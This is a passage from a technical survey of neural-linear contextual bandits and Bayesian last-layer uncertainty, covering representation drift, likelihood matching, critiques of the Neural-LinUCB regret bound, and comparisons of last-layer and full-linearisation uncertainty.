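Continuing to improve the basis can also remove the linear term from the regret bound. *Regret Analysis of Multi-task Representation Learning for Linear-Quadratic Adaptive Control* (Lee, Toso and colleagues, 2024) studies H related systems that share what they learn about a common basis while they run. In the easy case, the regret per system is of order √(T/H). In the hard case, the bound contains a term T^(3/4)/H^(1/5), which grows faster than √T, so over a long enough run the guarantee is worse than for a system learning alone.

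### Confidence sets on learned features

A safety constraint usually needs a confidence set that contains the truth. The ellipsoid can't contain the truth if pretraining has missed a necessary feature, so its validity has to be proved separately when the features are learned.

*Meta-Learning Hypothesis Spaces for Sequential Decision-making* (Kassraie, Rothfuss and Krause, 2022) gives such a proof for kernels, which measure the similarity of two inputs and correspond to feature maps that may have infinitely many features. The true kernel is a weighted sum of known candidates with unknown weights. The method fits all the offline tasks together, with a penalty that removes a candidate from every task at once if it contributes too little overall. The resulting confidence sets are valid with high probability, and with more offline data they become as tight as those built from the true kernel.

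Keeping an unnecessary candidate widens the confidence set, which still contains the truth, but dropping a necessary one can destroy coverage. The proof therefore requires every necessary candidate to contribute noticeably to the offline tasks, which is another form of task diversity. If a candidate matters only in the new task, the offline data contain no evidence for keeping it.

Realizability is still assumed here, but it now applies to the list of candidates, which must contain everything the new task needs. That is a weaker assumption than having the right features from the start, and a user can make it more likely to hold by adding candidates, though this requires more offline data. It doesn't cover the usual case, in which a network learns its own features and nobody has a list that contains the right ones.

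### Freezing or fine-tuning when the inputs change

The digit experiment favours fine-tuning, but the learner there received rewards for the new digits. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the new inputs arrive only after training. On average over ten tests, fine-tuning the whole network was 2 percentage points more accurate than training only the head when the test inputs resembled the training data, but 7 points less accurate when they differed.

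For example, suppose a network has a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and pretraining has found b₁ = b₂ = 1. The new task's true reward is 2(x₁ + x₂), which the frozen feature matches exactly with a head weight of 2. All the training data have x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. With the feature frozen, the head weight converges to 2, so the network correctly predicts 2 for the unfamiliar input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1.

Now suppose gradient descent adjusts both the head and the feature, starting with a head of 0. The head and b₁ grow until their product is 2. With small steps, the head ends at 1.25 and b₁ at 1.60. The training data don't affect b₂, so it stays at 1. The model fits the training data perfectly but predicts 1.25 instead of 2 for the unfamiliar input. Fine-tuning has changed the feature only in the direction the data cover, so a single head can no longer give correct predictions in both directions.

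If the head starts at 2, there is no error to correct and the feature does not change. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend fitting the head first and fine-tuning afterwards. On the same tests, this was 1 point better than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar inputs and 10 points better on changed ones. E2TC uses the same order for a related reason, since ridge regression gives gradient descent a starting point near the right weights.

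Freezing helps only if the pretrained features are good. If pretraining had produced b₂ = 0, the model would predict 0 from the frozen feature for the unfamiliar input. Fine-tuning on the familiar data wouldn't help either, and improving the prediction would require data on unfamiliar inputs.

Later work supports the two-step method. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, find that fitting the head first makes its weights large, which reduces later changes to the features. The large weights can also make the model's predicted probabilities less reliable, but a simple rescaling afterwards corrects much of this.

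Someone who needs a confidence set can still fine-tune by splitting the new data, using one part for fine-tuning and the other to compute a valid ellipsoid. Fine-tuning may reduce misspecification on inputs like the new data but increase it on inputs that neither part covers, as in the one-feature example.

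## What survives when the network keeps training?

Most neural-linear methods keep training the network on the rewards the learner collects, which breaks the guarantee for frozen features in two ways. The first is data reuse, where noise in the rewards shapes the features and the head is then fitted to the same rewards. The second is representation drift, where training changes the features of old inputs, so the stored matrix V no longer describes them. Fixing one problem tends to introduce the other.

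### Data reuse

Suppose the true expected reward is 0 for every input, and the noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.1. There are 100 records and a million candidate features, each of which equals +1 or −1 at random on every input. Keeping the candidate that correlates best with the rewards is a crude stand-in for training.

For a candidate picked in advance, the fitted weight lies within 0.02 of zero 95% of the time. The largest fitted weight among a million candidates is about 0.05 in size, nearly five standard deviations from zero. With λ = 1 and a norm bound of S = 0.1, the ellipsoid gives an interval around that weight with a half-width of 0.042, so the interval misses the true weight of 0 almost every time.

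The same feature would get a weight near zero if the linear model were fit on 100 fresh records, which is why splitting the data works, but a learner that retrains on its whole history has no fresh records.

### Representation drift

In the reading-time example, sports news had the features (1, 0) and essays had (0, 1). V had 10 and 1 on its diagonal, which gave an uncertainty of 0.1 for sports news and 1 for essays.

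Suppose retraining swaps the two units, so that sports news becomes (0, 1) and essays become (1, 0). The network's own predictions don't change, because its output weights swap too. But the stored V now gives an uncertainty of 0.1 for essays, which the editor has never tested, and 1 for sports news. The stored head predicts 1.8 minutes for essays and 0 for sports news. Real training rarely swaps units so cleanly, but it can rotate and stretch the features with a similar effect.

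### Recomputing V

The simplest fix is to store every raw input and recompute V and θ̂ after each retraining, as Riquelme and colleagues did. In the example, the nine sports records then give a V with 1 and 10 on its diagonal, and the uncertainty is correct again.

Recomputing the features removes drift but not data reuse, because the new features depend on the noise in all the old rewards. The learner can instead store each record's features as they were when it acted. Those features can't depend on that record's noise, so the timing condition of the ellipsoid proof holds. But V then mixes features from many networks, and usually no single θ* fits them all.

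Recomputing also becomes demanding over many rounds, because total computation grows with the square of the number of rounds and memory grows linearly. When Riquelme and colleagues kept only a limited number of records, performance dropped significantly. This is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier information as it trains on new data.

### Likelihood matching

Zahavy and Mannor proposed a repair that needs only a small memory. Their learner stores 100 raw records per action and uses Thompson sampling. After each retraining, it does the following for every action:

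1. It computes the old and the new features of the stored records.
2. It computes the old uncertainty at each stored record, φ_oldᵀV_old⁻¹φ_old.
3. It searches for a new matrix V₀ such that φ_newᵀV₀⁻¹φ_new is as close as possible to the old uncertainty at those records.
4. It uses V₀ as the prior precision for the new head and the network's own output weights as the prior mean, then continues with the stored records as data.

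The third step is a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. Solving it took 10 to 30 seconds per action on a laptop.

V₀ carries over how much the learner has explored, including what it learned from records it has since deleted. But the match constrains V₀ only at the stored inputs. In the swapped example, one stored sports record fixes the uncertainty for sports at 0.1 but does not constrain the value for essays. The experiments used 50 features, so V₀ has 1,275 free entries per action, while 100 records give only 100 equations. Many matrices therefore fit those records equally well but give different values for other inputs.

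Zahavy and Mannor show that the method can reproduce the full-memory regression exactly if every representation is realizable and certain matrices are invertible. Their derivation also treats the old and new features as linear functions of the raw input, which excludes the nonlinear features people use networks for. They acknowledge that realizability "defeats the purpose of using neural networks", since a learner that already has exact features does not need to learn them.

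Even with fixed features, the standard regret proof for Thompson sampling doesn't cover Riquelme and colleagues' regression. The regression estimates the noise level as well as the weights, so the distribution of each weight has heavy tails, and Zahavy and Mannor point out that the proof doesn't allow for them.

### How well does matching work?

In a test on Statlog, where the learner has to identify the state of a space shuttle's radiator, the network retrained every 400 rounds. Without the matched V₀, regret jumped after each retraining because the learner started testing bad actions from scratch. The matched V₀ made these jumps much smaller.

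The main comparison used ten data sets, with 5,000 rounds and 50 runs each. The table shows average total reward on seven of them, where higher is better. "Mean only" uses the network's output weights as the prior mean but doesn't match V₀.

| Data set | Linear, raw inputs | Neural-linear, all records | Matched, 100 records per action | Mean only | No prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,022 | 10,880 | 10,923 | 9,442 | 7,613 |
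| Covertype | 3,054 | 2,898 | 2,828 | 2,347 | 2,334 |
| Census | 1,792 | 2,136 | 2,023 | 1,873 | 1,944 |
| Statlog | 4,483 | 4,781 | 4,825 | 4,681 | 4,623 |
| Epileptic | 1,203 | 1,707 | 1,717 | 1,573 | 1,411 |
| Jester | 14,080 | 12,819 | 9,624 | 10,996 | 11,114 |
| Smartphones | 3,086 | 3,644 | 2,660 | 3,065 | 2,852 |

Matching improved the limited-memory learner on eight of the ten data sets, and on several the learner came close to the one with full memory. On Jester and Smartphones, however, the learner with matching earned about a quarter less than the one with full memory and did worse than with no prior. A badly determined V₀ could explain this, but the experiments don't test whether it does. The claim that the method is resilient to forgetting therefore holds for most of these data sets but not all.

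Matching also worked on text. When guessing star ratings from Amazon phone reviews, it earned 3,144, compared with 3,156 with full memory. A learner that explored by taking random actions at a fixed rate earned 2,964, even at the best of the ten rates tried.

Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching*, made the method fully online. The network and V₀ change together in every round, and a gradient step followed by an eigenvalue correction replaces the semidefinite program. They report performance comparable to that with unlimited memory. They relax exact realizability but still assume that every representation the network produces during training fits the rewards to within some ε.

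The pseudocode for the online version seems to count records repeatedly. In each round it adds the current data matrix to V₀, then rebuilds the data matrix from the records still in memory. Under a literal reading, a record kept in memory for 100 rounds counts at least 100 times, which would make the error bars far too narrow. The actual code may avoid this.

### Neural-LinUCB

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, aimed to prove a regret bound for a neural-linear method that keeps training. They describe their result as the first of its kind. The algorithm, Neural-LinUCB, works as follows:

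1. In each round, it computes the features φ(x; w) of every action, where w stands for all the weights in the hidden layers.
2. It takes the action with the highest value of θ̂ᵀφ + α‖φ‖_{V⁻¹}, as in an optimistic linear bandit.
3. It adds φφᵀ to V and updates θ̂ by ridge regression. It never recomputes the features of old records.
4. Every H rounds, it resets w to its random starting value w₀ and takes n gradient steps to reduce Σ(θ̂_iᵀφ(x_i; w) − y_i)². Here θ̂_i is the head that the learner had after round i.

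The algorithm therefore avoids data reuse in the linear fit and accepts drift. To control the drift, the proof uses the neural tangent kernel, whose matrix over all TK pairs of round and action is again H (in bold in the preprint, and unrelated to the H rounds above). The main assumptions are:

- Every raw input has length 1, and its second half repeats its first half.
- At w₀, the gradient of the features changes by at most ℓ times the distance between two inputs.
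- The smallest eigenvalue of H is at least some λ₀ > 0.
- The head θ* has bounded length.

For a network with L hidden layers of width m and d features in the last one, the regret bound is, up to constants and some logarithms,

α√(Td log(1 + TG²/(λd))) + ℓL³d^(5/2)·T·‖r − r̃‖_{H⁻¹}/m^(1/6).

G bounds the length of the feature vectors. The first term is the usual linear bandit bound, with α in place of the radius β. The second term accounts for the regret added by learning the features. The vector r holds the true expected rewards of all TK pairs, and r̃ holds the network's predictions for them.

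Xu and colleagues assume that ‖r − r̃‖_{H⁻¹} stays below a constant. If the network width m is at least T³, where T is the number of rounds, then m^(1/6) is at least √T, and they conclude that the whole bound is of order √T. For the 15,000 rounds in their experiments, this condition requires about 3.4 trillion units per layer, but the networks they used had 2,000.

The assumption on ‖r − r̃‖_{H⁻¹} is strong because the vector gains entries every round. Suppose the predictions are off by 0.1 in a pattern the kernel doesn't capture, and the diagonal entries of H are about 1. The norm is then at least about 0.1√(TK), which is 32 for 15,000 rounds and seven actions. The last step of the proof also replaces the 7/3 power of this norm with the norm itself, which is valid only if the norm is bounded. With the correct power and a norm that grows like √T, the width would have to be of order T¹⁰.

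### Does the network in the proof learn anything?

The starting weights come in mirrored pairs that cancel when the two halves of the input are equal. As Xu and colleagues note, this makes every feature exactly zero at w₀. They don't discuss what this does to the algorithm, but their definitions imply that it never learns:

- Until the first retraining, all features are zero, so ridge regression returns θ̂_i = 0 in every round.
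- The retraining loss contains w only through θ̂_iᵀφ(x_i; w). Since every θ̂_i is zero, the loss doesn't depend on w, and its gradient is zero.
- The weights therefore stay at w₀, the features stay at zero, and the next period starts in the same position.

Every action has a score of zero in every round, so the choice depends only on how the program breaks ties.

A small change would get training started, such as using the random initial head in the retraining loss. But the theorem also requires a tiny step size. In the proof, this keeps the weights within about 1/(√m·T^(9/2)) of w₀. (The lemma itself states a slightly different power, but the proof and the step size both use this one.) The gradient of the features is at most of order √(dLm). Since the features start at zero, their length can't exceed the product of these two numbers by much. The width cancels, and dropping factors that only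 make the result smaller leaves

‖φ(x; w)‖ ≤ C√d/T^(9/2).

With 15,000 rounds and 54 features, this is about 10⁻¹⁸, ignoring the constant C. V then stays equal to λI to about 30 decimal places, so the learner's uncertainty hardly changes as it collects data. Predicted rewards are at most about 10⁻³², while the exploration bonus can be around 10⁻²⁰ even with the small α = 0.02 from the experiments, so the learner would nearly always take the action with the longest feature vector, regardless of past rewards.

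The argument for m ≥ T³ gets regret of order √T for such a learner by treating ℓ as a constant, but ℓ grows with m. The entries of H are close to inner products of gradients divided by m. If the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least λ₀, the gradients at any two inputs must differ by at least about √(λ₀m). Inputs of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so ℓ must grow like √m. The second term of the bound is then of order m^(1/3)·T, which gets worse as the network gets wider. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out regret proportional to T, which a learner that never trains can have.

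These problems follow from the definitions in the 2020 preprint. The conference version, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2022), claims the same √T rate, but its proof may differ.

The experiments presumably used a different starting point, because the method learned in them. On Statlog, Magic and Covertype, it had lower regret, averaged over ten runs, than NeuralUCB (the whole-network method of Zhou and colleagues), Riquelme and colleagues' method, and a linear bandit on raw inputs. It was also faster than NeuralUCB, taking 783 seconds against 19,028 on Statlog and 3,443 against 11,941 on Covertype. These results are evidence for training the features and exploring with the last layer, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

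### Bounds for very wide networks

The problem with tiny features is specific to Neural-LinUCB, but proofs based on the neural tangent kernel have a related limitation. They limit drift by assuming a network so wide that it fits the data while its weights stay close to their starting values. Nabati and colleagues note that the representation then barely changes during training, so the resulting bounds apply mainly to nearly fixed random features. Riquelme and colleagues, however, saw features change in networks of ordinary size.

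Recent work has reduced the required width, but not to practical sizes. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, by Oh, Park and Paik, studies a learner that picks two actions and sees only which one wins. Its analysis lowers the width from order T¹⁴ to order T⁶, where T is the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds, the width falls from 10⁴² to 10¹⁸ units, ignoring constants and logarithms.

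The kernel bounds can also be vacuous at any width. The bound of Zhou and colleagues is useful only if the effective dimension stays small. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) proves that an adversary can choose contexts and rewards that make this bound grow at least linearly in T. The same holds for the bound on Neural Thompson Sampling.

For example, suppose no context resembles any other, so all eigenvalues of H equal 1, and take λ = 1. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the effective dimension is 20,000 × log 2/log 20,001, or about 1,400. Multiplying this by √T gives about 140,000, but the learner can lose at most 10,000.

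Deb and colleagues present their regret bound, of order √(KT) up to logarithms, as an improvement because it contains no effective dimension and allows an adversary to choose the contexts. But no learner can achieve such a bound on every problem. Suppose each round offers two new, unrelated contexts, each with a reward of 0 or 1 set by its own fair coin flip. The better of the two has an average reward of 0.75, while any learner averages 0.5, so the expected regret after 10,000 rounds is 2,500, compared with 141 for √(KT). If the theorem covers this case, some quantity hidden in its notation must grow with T.

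The criticism of the older bounds is correct, but part of the linear growth comes from the problem itself. The effective dimension at least shows how much can be learned about one context from another.

### Paying for every feature map at once

Another approach handles both data reuse and drift, but it has a drawback. The learner keeps a set of complete prediction functions, each with its own feature map and head, instead of building a confidence set for the head on the network's current features.

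Suppose there are N candidate functions and one of them, f*, is exactly right. Let f̂ be the candidate with the smallest squared error on the data so far. The betting argument behind the ellipsoid works for each candidate separately, and adding up the N failure probabilities gives, with probability at least 1 − δ in all rounds,

Σ(f̂(x_s) − f*(x_s))² ≤ 8σ² log(N/δ).

The confidence set contains every candidate whose predictions on past inputs are this close to those of f̂. Reusing data doesn't invalidate the bound, because the bound holds whichever of the N candidates the noise leads the learner to select. Drift isn't a problem either, because the learner compares predictions on raw inputs and never stores a matrix in an old network's coordinates.

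The price depends on log N, so a list of feature maps costs little. Take heads with 16 weights, each stored with 10 bits, and σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 as before. With one feature map, the bound on the sum of squares is 9.1. With a million feature maps it is 10.2, which widens the set by only about 6%. (If the true weights fall between the stored values, the rounding adds a small misspecification.)

For a whole network with 100,000 weights of 10 bits each, log N is about 693,000 and the bound is about 55,000. Over 10,000 records, that allows a root-mean-square error of 2.4, even though rewards lie between 0 and 1. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 5.5 million records. Many weight settings give the same function, so counting distinct functions would tighten the bound, but nobody has a count that is both valid and small for networks in general.

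The regret bound depends on the same logarithm. Deb and colleagues restate a result of Foster and Rakhlin, in which a learner that explores according to predicted gaps has regret of order √(KTR) over T rounds with K actions, where R is the excess squared error of its predictions. A weighted average of N candidates' predictions achieves an R of order log N. With five actions and a million rounds, √(KT log N) is about 25,000 for the million feature maps above. For the whole network it is 1.9 million, which exceeds the largest possible regret.

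Low regret of this kind doesn't imply narrow intervals everywhere. Two candidates can agree on all past inputs and disagree on the next one, as with the two truths about medium-length articles, and a class as flexible as a network contains many such pairs. Calculating the interval also means searching the whole class for the most extreme candidate that still fits, which is feasible for a short list but not for a network.

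### Features that let the regret stop growing

Some feature maps that fit the rewards exactly are much better for exploration than others. With the right one, an optimistic learner makes only a limited number of mistakes, so its regret stays below a constant however long it runs.

The condition is that the features of the best actions, taken over all contexts, span the features of all other actions. For example, suppose there are two equally common contexts with two actions each, and the true weights are 1 and 0.8.

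| Context | Action | Features | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | Worse | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| 2 | Better | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| 2 | Worse | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |

A learner that always takes the better action observes both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it keeps learning about the worse actions without taking them. With σ = 0.1, λ = 1 and S = 1.3, about 300 observations in each direction make the intervals narrow enough to rule out further mistakes with 95% confidence.

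A map with four features, one for each combination of context and action, also fits the rewards exactly. But with this map, playing the better actions gives the learner no information about the worse ones. The radius of the confidence set keeps growing slowly, so the optimistic learner has to retry the worse actions from time to time, and its regret grows like log T.

A learner with a list of candidate maps can look for the helpful property while it acts. It drops maps that fit the data worse than noise can explain, which adds another log N to the regret bound. It then computes Σφφᵀ over the actions taken so far for each remaining map and uses the map whose matrix has the largest minimum eigenvalue. The regret can stay bounded if the list contains an exact map with the property and the wrong maps are detectably wrong on the actions the learner takes. Without the second condition, the learner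 can keep using a map that fits only those actions.

A network that keeps training has no such list, but its training loss could include a term that rewards a large smallest eigenvalue. Ordinary training can shrink that eigenvalue. In Terekhov's digit experiment, it made the features collapse onto a few directions, leaving little information in the rest.

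## Does uncertainty in the last layer capture uncertainty in the network?

A Bayesian last layer treats every earlier layer as known. Its error bars therefore leave out the uncertainty from other features that would have fitted the data equally well, and they miss any difference between inputs that the features map to the same values. Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about how much this matters, largely because they set the scale of the prior differently.

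### What the last layer computes

For an input with features φ, the predicted outcome has mean θ̂ᵀφ and variance

σ²φᵀV⁻¹φ + σ²,

with θ̂ and V as before and the second term for noise. The user still has to choose σ and the ridge penalty λ, usually by maximising the marginal likelihood. This is the probability density that the model assigns to the observed outcomes y before it has learned anything about θ:

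log p(y) = −½yᵀC⁻¹y − ½ log det C − (n/2) log 2π, with C = σ²(I + ΦΦᵀ/λ).

C is the covariance of the outcomes under the model, so records with similar features should have similar outcomes. When the features are frozen, only two numbers are fitted, so the risk of overfitting them is small. But many methods also train the feature map on the same objective.

The determinant involves all the records at once, which makes this slow on large data sets. In *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024) therefore maximise a lower bound. They keep a Gaussian over the head, with mean m and covariance S, and train m, S and the network together on small batches. In regression, each record adds

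log N(y; mᵀφ, σ²) − φᵀSφ/(2σ²)

to the bound, where N is the normal density, and a further term keeps the Gaussian close to the prior. If φ is frozen, the best m and S are exactly the posterior above. The variational method therefore gives something new only when the features are still changing, or in classification, where the posterior has no exact formula.

### Feature collapse

Suppose a network predicts reading time as θ(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where x₁ = 1 marks sports news and x₂ = 1 marks an article behind a paywall. The expression in brackets is the only feature. The editor has nine records, all of sports articles without a paywall, and training on them gives b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0 and θ = 1.

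With λ = σ = 1, the variance of the expected reading time for such an article is 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1. A sports article behind a paywall has the same feature value, so its variance is also 0.1, although the editor has no data on paywalls. After a million more records of articles without a paywall, both variances would be about one millionth. No choice of λ or σ can give the two articles different variances, because the variance depends on the input only through φ.

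Training on the marginal likelihood can encourage a network to map different inputs to the same features. Take two records that both have an outcome of 1, with feature vectors of length 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and a prior variance of 1 for each weight. If the feature vectors are perpendicular, log p(y) is −1.0, leaving out the constant. If they are identical, it is 1.5, so the data are about 12 times as likely. Most of the gain comes from the determinant of the outcomes' covariance matrix, which falls from 1.02 to 0.02. Merging two records with the same outcome is reasonable, but a network that learns to do this may also map unfamiliar inputs to the same feature vector.

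In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on top of a network's features and trains both together. They point out that once training has found the best output scale, the first term of log p(y) equals −n/2 for any features. Training can then raise log p(y) directly only by shrinking the determinant, which approaches zero as features line up. The fit still matters indirectly, because features that fit badly need a larger scale. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) had found in toy experiments that such training can overfit more than ordinary maximum-likelihood training.

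In a test with two clusters of points in the plane, an unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line. It placed a marked point that was far from both clusters on top of one of them.

The image test measured whether a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, was more uncertain about pictures of house numbers than about familiar images. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. One deep kernel method scored 0.498 with an ordinary network and 0.959 with a network designed to prevent collapse. Another improved from 0.876 to 0.958. Accuracy on familiar images was between 93% and 96% in all four cases, so it did not reveal the poor uncertainty estimates. The two networks also had different architectures, so the comparison is weaker evidence for the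 remedy than the scores suggest.

### Features that preserve distances

The remedy is to require, for some positive constants a and b, that

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖

for any two inputs. The lower limit rules out collapse, and the upper one keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compare three ways to achieve this:

- A penalty on the network's gradients is easy to add, but it enforces the limits only loosely and is sensitive to the weight of the penalty.
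- Reversible networks can guarantee both limits, but they use much more memory and can be hard to train.
- Residual connections with spectral normalisation limit how far each layer can stretch its input. The team chose this option, and their model trained only 3% slower than a standard classifier.

A residual block outputs its input x plus a correction g(x). If g stretches distances by a factor of at most c < 1, the block changes them by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.5, ten blocks together can change distances by a factor anywhere from about 0.001 to 58. The guarantee therefore allows distances between inputs to shrink almost to zero, and the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

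The larger drawback is that the constraint applies during training, so it doesn't help someone who has received a frozen network. It also forces the features to encode differences that don't matter for the task, since distances between raw images are only weakly related to their content. This can spread the features over more directions and raise the effective dimension, as Terekhov's penalties did.

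Even when features preserve distances well, a linear head's uncertainty can become small where it has no data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained SNGP, an earlier distance-preserving method with a finite number of features, on one-dimensional data with a gap in the middle. Its interval in the gap was wide with 1,000 points, but with a million it was as narrow as the interval near the data. The same happened in the article-length example, where data at both ends determined θ, and θ determined the answer in the middle. The team's own model uses a Gaussian process with infinitely many features, and its uncertainty stayed high in the gap.

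### Adding gradients from the earlier layers

Another approach keeps the trained network as it is but allows for uncertainty about its earlier weights. Let J(x) be the gradient of the prediction with respect to all the weights, at their trained values. Linearising the network means treating the prediction as linear in small changes to the weights, with J(x) as the coefficients. The Bayesian formulas then apply with J(x) in place of φ(x). The entries of J(x) for the last layer's weights are φ(x), so the full linearisation keeps the last-layer features and adds others.

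In the paywall example, J(x) is (x₁, x₂, x₁), with one entry each for b₁, b₂ and θ. If each weight has a prior variance of 1, the variance is 0.105 for a familiar article and 1.105 for one behind a paywall. The second is higher because the full linearisation includes uncertainty about b₂, which the data do not constrain.

A real network has too many weights for this calculation to be practical in most cases. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, approximate it at roughly the computational cost of a last layer:

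1. Compute the features φ and the gradients g for the earlier weights at the training inputs.
2. Use least squares to find the matrix A for which Aφ best predicts g.
3. Use φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ/σ² + (I + AᵀA)⁻¹)⁻¹φ as the variance of the expected outcome.

A plain last layer with a prior variance of 1 has I in place of (I + AᵀA)⁻¹. Since AᵀA has no negative eigenvalues, the new variance is never lower than the plain last layer's at any input. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues present this theorem as correcting the last layer's tendency to underestimate uncertainty.

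The formula shows that the method is equivalent to a last layer with the same features and a wider prior, with covariance I + AᵀA. Multiplying the prior variance by any number above 1 would also satisfy the theorem, so the theorem doesn't show that the new variance is the right size. The new variance also depends on the input only through φ, so inputs that the network maps to the same features still get the same variance.

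| Method | Familiar article | Article behind a paywall |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Last layer with projected gradients | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Full linearisation | 0.105 | 1.105 |

The approximation matches the full linearisation where there are data but misses almost all of the variance where there are none. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues bound this difference, but their bound depends on how well Aφ predicts the gradients at the new input. They show that a few directions account for most of the gradients' variation in their networks, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove the last-layer features capture those directions.

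Their experiments still show clear improvements over a plain last layer. The regression tests used small networks with two hidden layers of 50 units and 20 random seeds. The score is the negative log-likelihood, which is high if errors are large compared with the predicted variance, or if the predicted variance is larger than it needs to be. Regret on the wheel bandit is again scaled so that random play scores 100.

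| Test | Plain last layer | With projected gradients | Variational last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, negative log-likelihood | 2.78 | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Concrete, negative log-likelihood | 3.39 | 3.10 | 3.19 |
| Energy, negative log-likelihood | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Wheel, δ = 0.95, regret | 12.1 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Wheel, δ = 0.99, regret | 55.8 | 21.8 | 24.4 |
| Red against white wine, AUROC | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

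The last column weakens the team's explanation. The variational method also models uncertainty only in the last layer, yet it does about as well on the bandit and on the wine test. So ignoring uncertainty in the earlier layers can't be the only cause of the plain version's poor results. An unsuitable prior may be another cause. The team describes tuning the noise variance but not the prior variance, and on the wheel, where rewards can reach 50, a wider prior leads to more exploration.

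The Boston result is also unstable. In the main comparison, the method scored 2.62 with only 40% of the records. In a separate test of how much data it needs, it scored 2.79 with anywhere from 50% to 90% of them, no better than the plain last layer.

### The case that the last layer is enough

Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, compare the last layer directly with the full linearisation. They estimate uncertainty from samples to avoid huge matrices. For each sample, they add random noise to the trained weights, then run gradient descent on the linearised model until it roughly fits the training data again. The spread of the samples' predictions at a new input is the uncertainty estimate. For the last-layer version, they add noise to and train only the head's weights.

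This procedure assumes that the outcomes have no noise. With more records than features, the last layer should then have no uncertainty, unless the feature vectors have no component along some directions. In trained networks, these components are close to zero along many directions, and gradient descent makes little progress along those directions before it stops. The samples keep their initial noise along them, so the uncertainty depends partly on how long the user trains each sample.

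The last layer had the better average negative log-likelihood on seven of nine regression data sets, often by less than the variation between runs. The table shows AUROC scores for larger networks, computed from the variance of the predicted class's probability. The first score measures how well this variance separates wrong predictions from right ones, and the second measures how well it separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network classified correctly.

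| Network and data | Errors: last layer / full | Unfamiliar images: last layer / full | Time: last layer / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 0.922 / 0.906 | 0.896 / 0.896 | 34 s / 7.6 min |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 0.826 / 0.770 | 0.838 / 0.792 | 33 s / 7.4 min |
| ResNet50, house numbers | 0.915 / 0.910 | 0.904 / 0.922 | 5.4 min / 92 min |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.811 / 0.813 | 0.773 / 0.796 | 10.7 h / 22 h |
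| GPT-2, film reviews | 0.823 / 0.842 | not tested | 0.26 h / 2.55 h |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that there is no practical difference in quality, while the last layer takes much less computation. That fairly summarises the averages, but the full results show a small pattern. They cover eight combinations of network and data, each with two measures of uncertainty. For unfamiliar images, the full linearisation scored higher in 13 of the 16 comparisons. For errors on familiar images, the last layer scored higher in 10 of 16. This is weak evidence, because the differences are mostly small and the comparisons aren't independent, but it is the pattern to expect if some unfamiliar images have collapsed onto familiar features.

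### How much does the theory add?

The theoretical part of the paper compares the marginal likelihoods of the two models. The analysis is for a network with random weights, in the limit where the number of records and the widths of all layers grow in proportion. The outcomes are noise with variance 1, unrelated to the inputs. If the layer widths are much larger than the number of records, both models reach the best possible marginal likelihood, given a suitable prior.

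If there are many more records than units, only the full linearisation reaches it. The last layer's negative log marginal likelihood per record then tends to

½(1/τ + log τ + log 2π),

where τ is the noise variance that the user assumes. For τ = 0.01 this is 48.6, compared with a best possible value of 1.42. A head with few features can't reproduce so many random numbers, while the whole network has enough weights to do so. With τ = 1, the true variance of the outcomes, the formula also gives 1.42. The last layer's disadvantage is therefore an inability to fit noise, which is hardly a fault.

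This is also the usual regime in practice. The last layer of ResNet50 has 2,048 features and ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, or about 625 images per feature. Wilson and colleagues argue that the gap is an artefact of random weights, because the last layer overtakes the full linearisation once they train the network.

That argument isn't evidence about uncertainty, because the same outcomes were used to train the prior mean and then to test it. After training, the network's own predictions serve as the prior mean, so the errors on the training data are close to zero, the fit term nearly vanishes, and the comparison depends almost entirely on the determinant. The kernel matrix of the full linearisation equals that of the last layer plus a contribution from the earlier layers, so with the same prior scale its determinant can't be smaller. The last layer is therefore bound to score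 higher, and a model with no uncertainty at all would score higher still.

The theory also doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs. A marginal likelihood depends only on the training data, and the theorem doesn't compare the two models' variances at any test point. The case for the last layer therefore rests on the experiments.

### Do the two results conflict?

The two teams asked different questions, so their results are compatible. By default, with the same prior variance for every weight, the last layer's variance is never higher than the full linearisation's at any input, for the same reason as in the theorem of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues.

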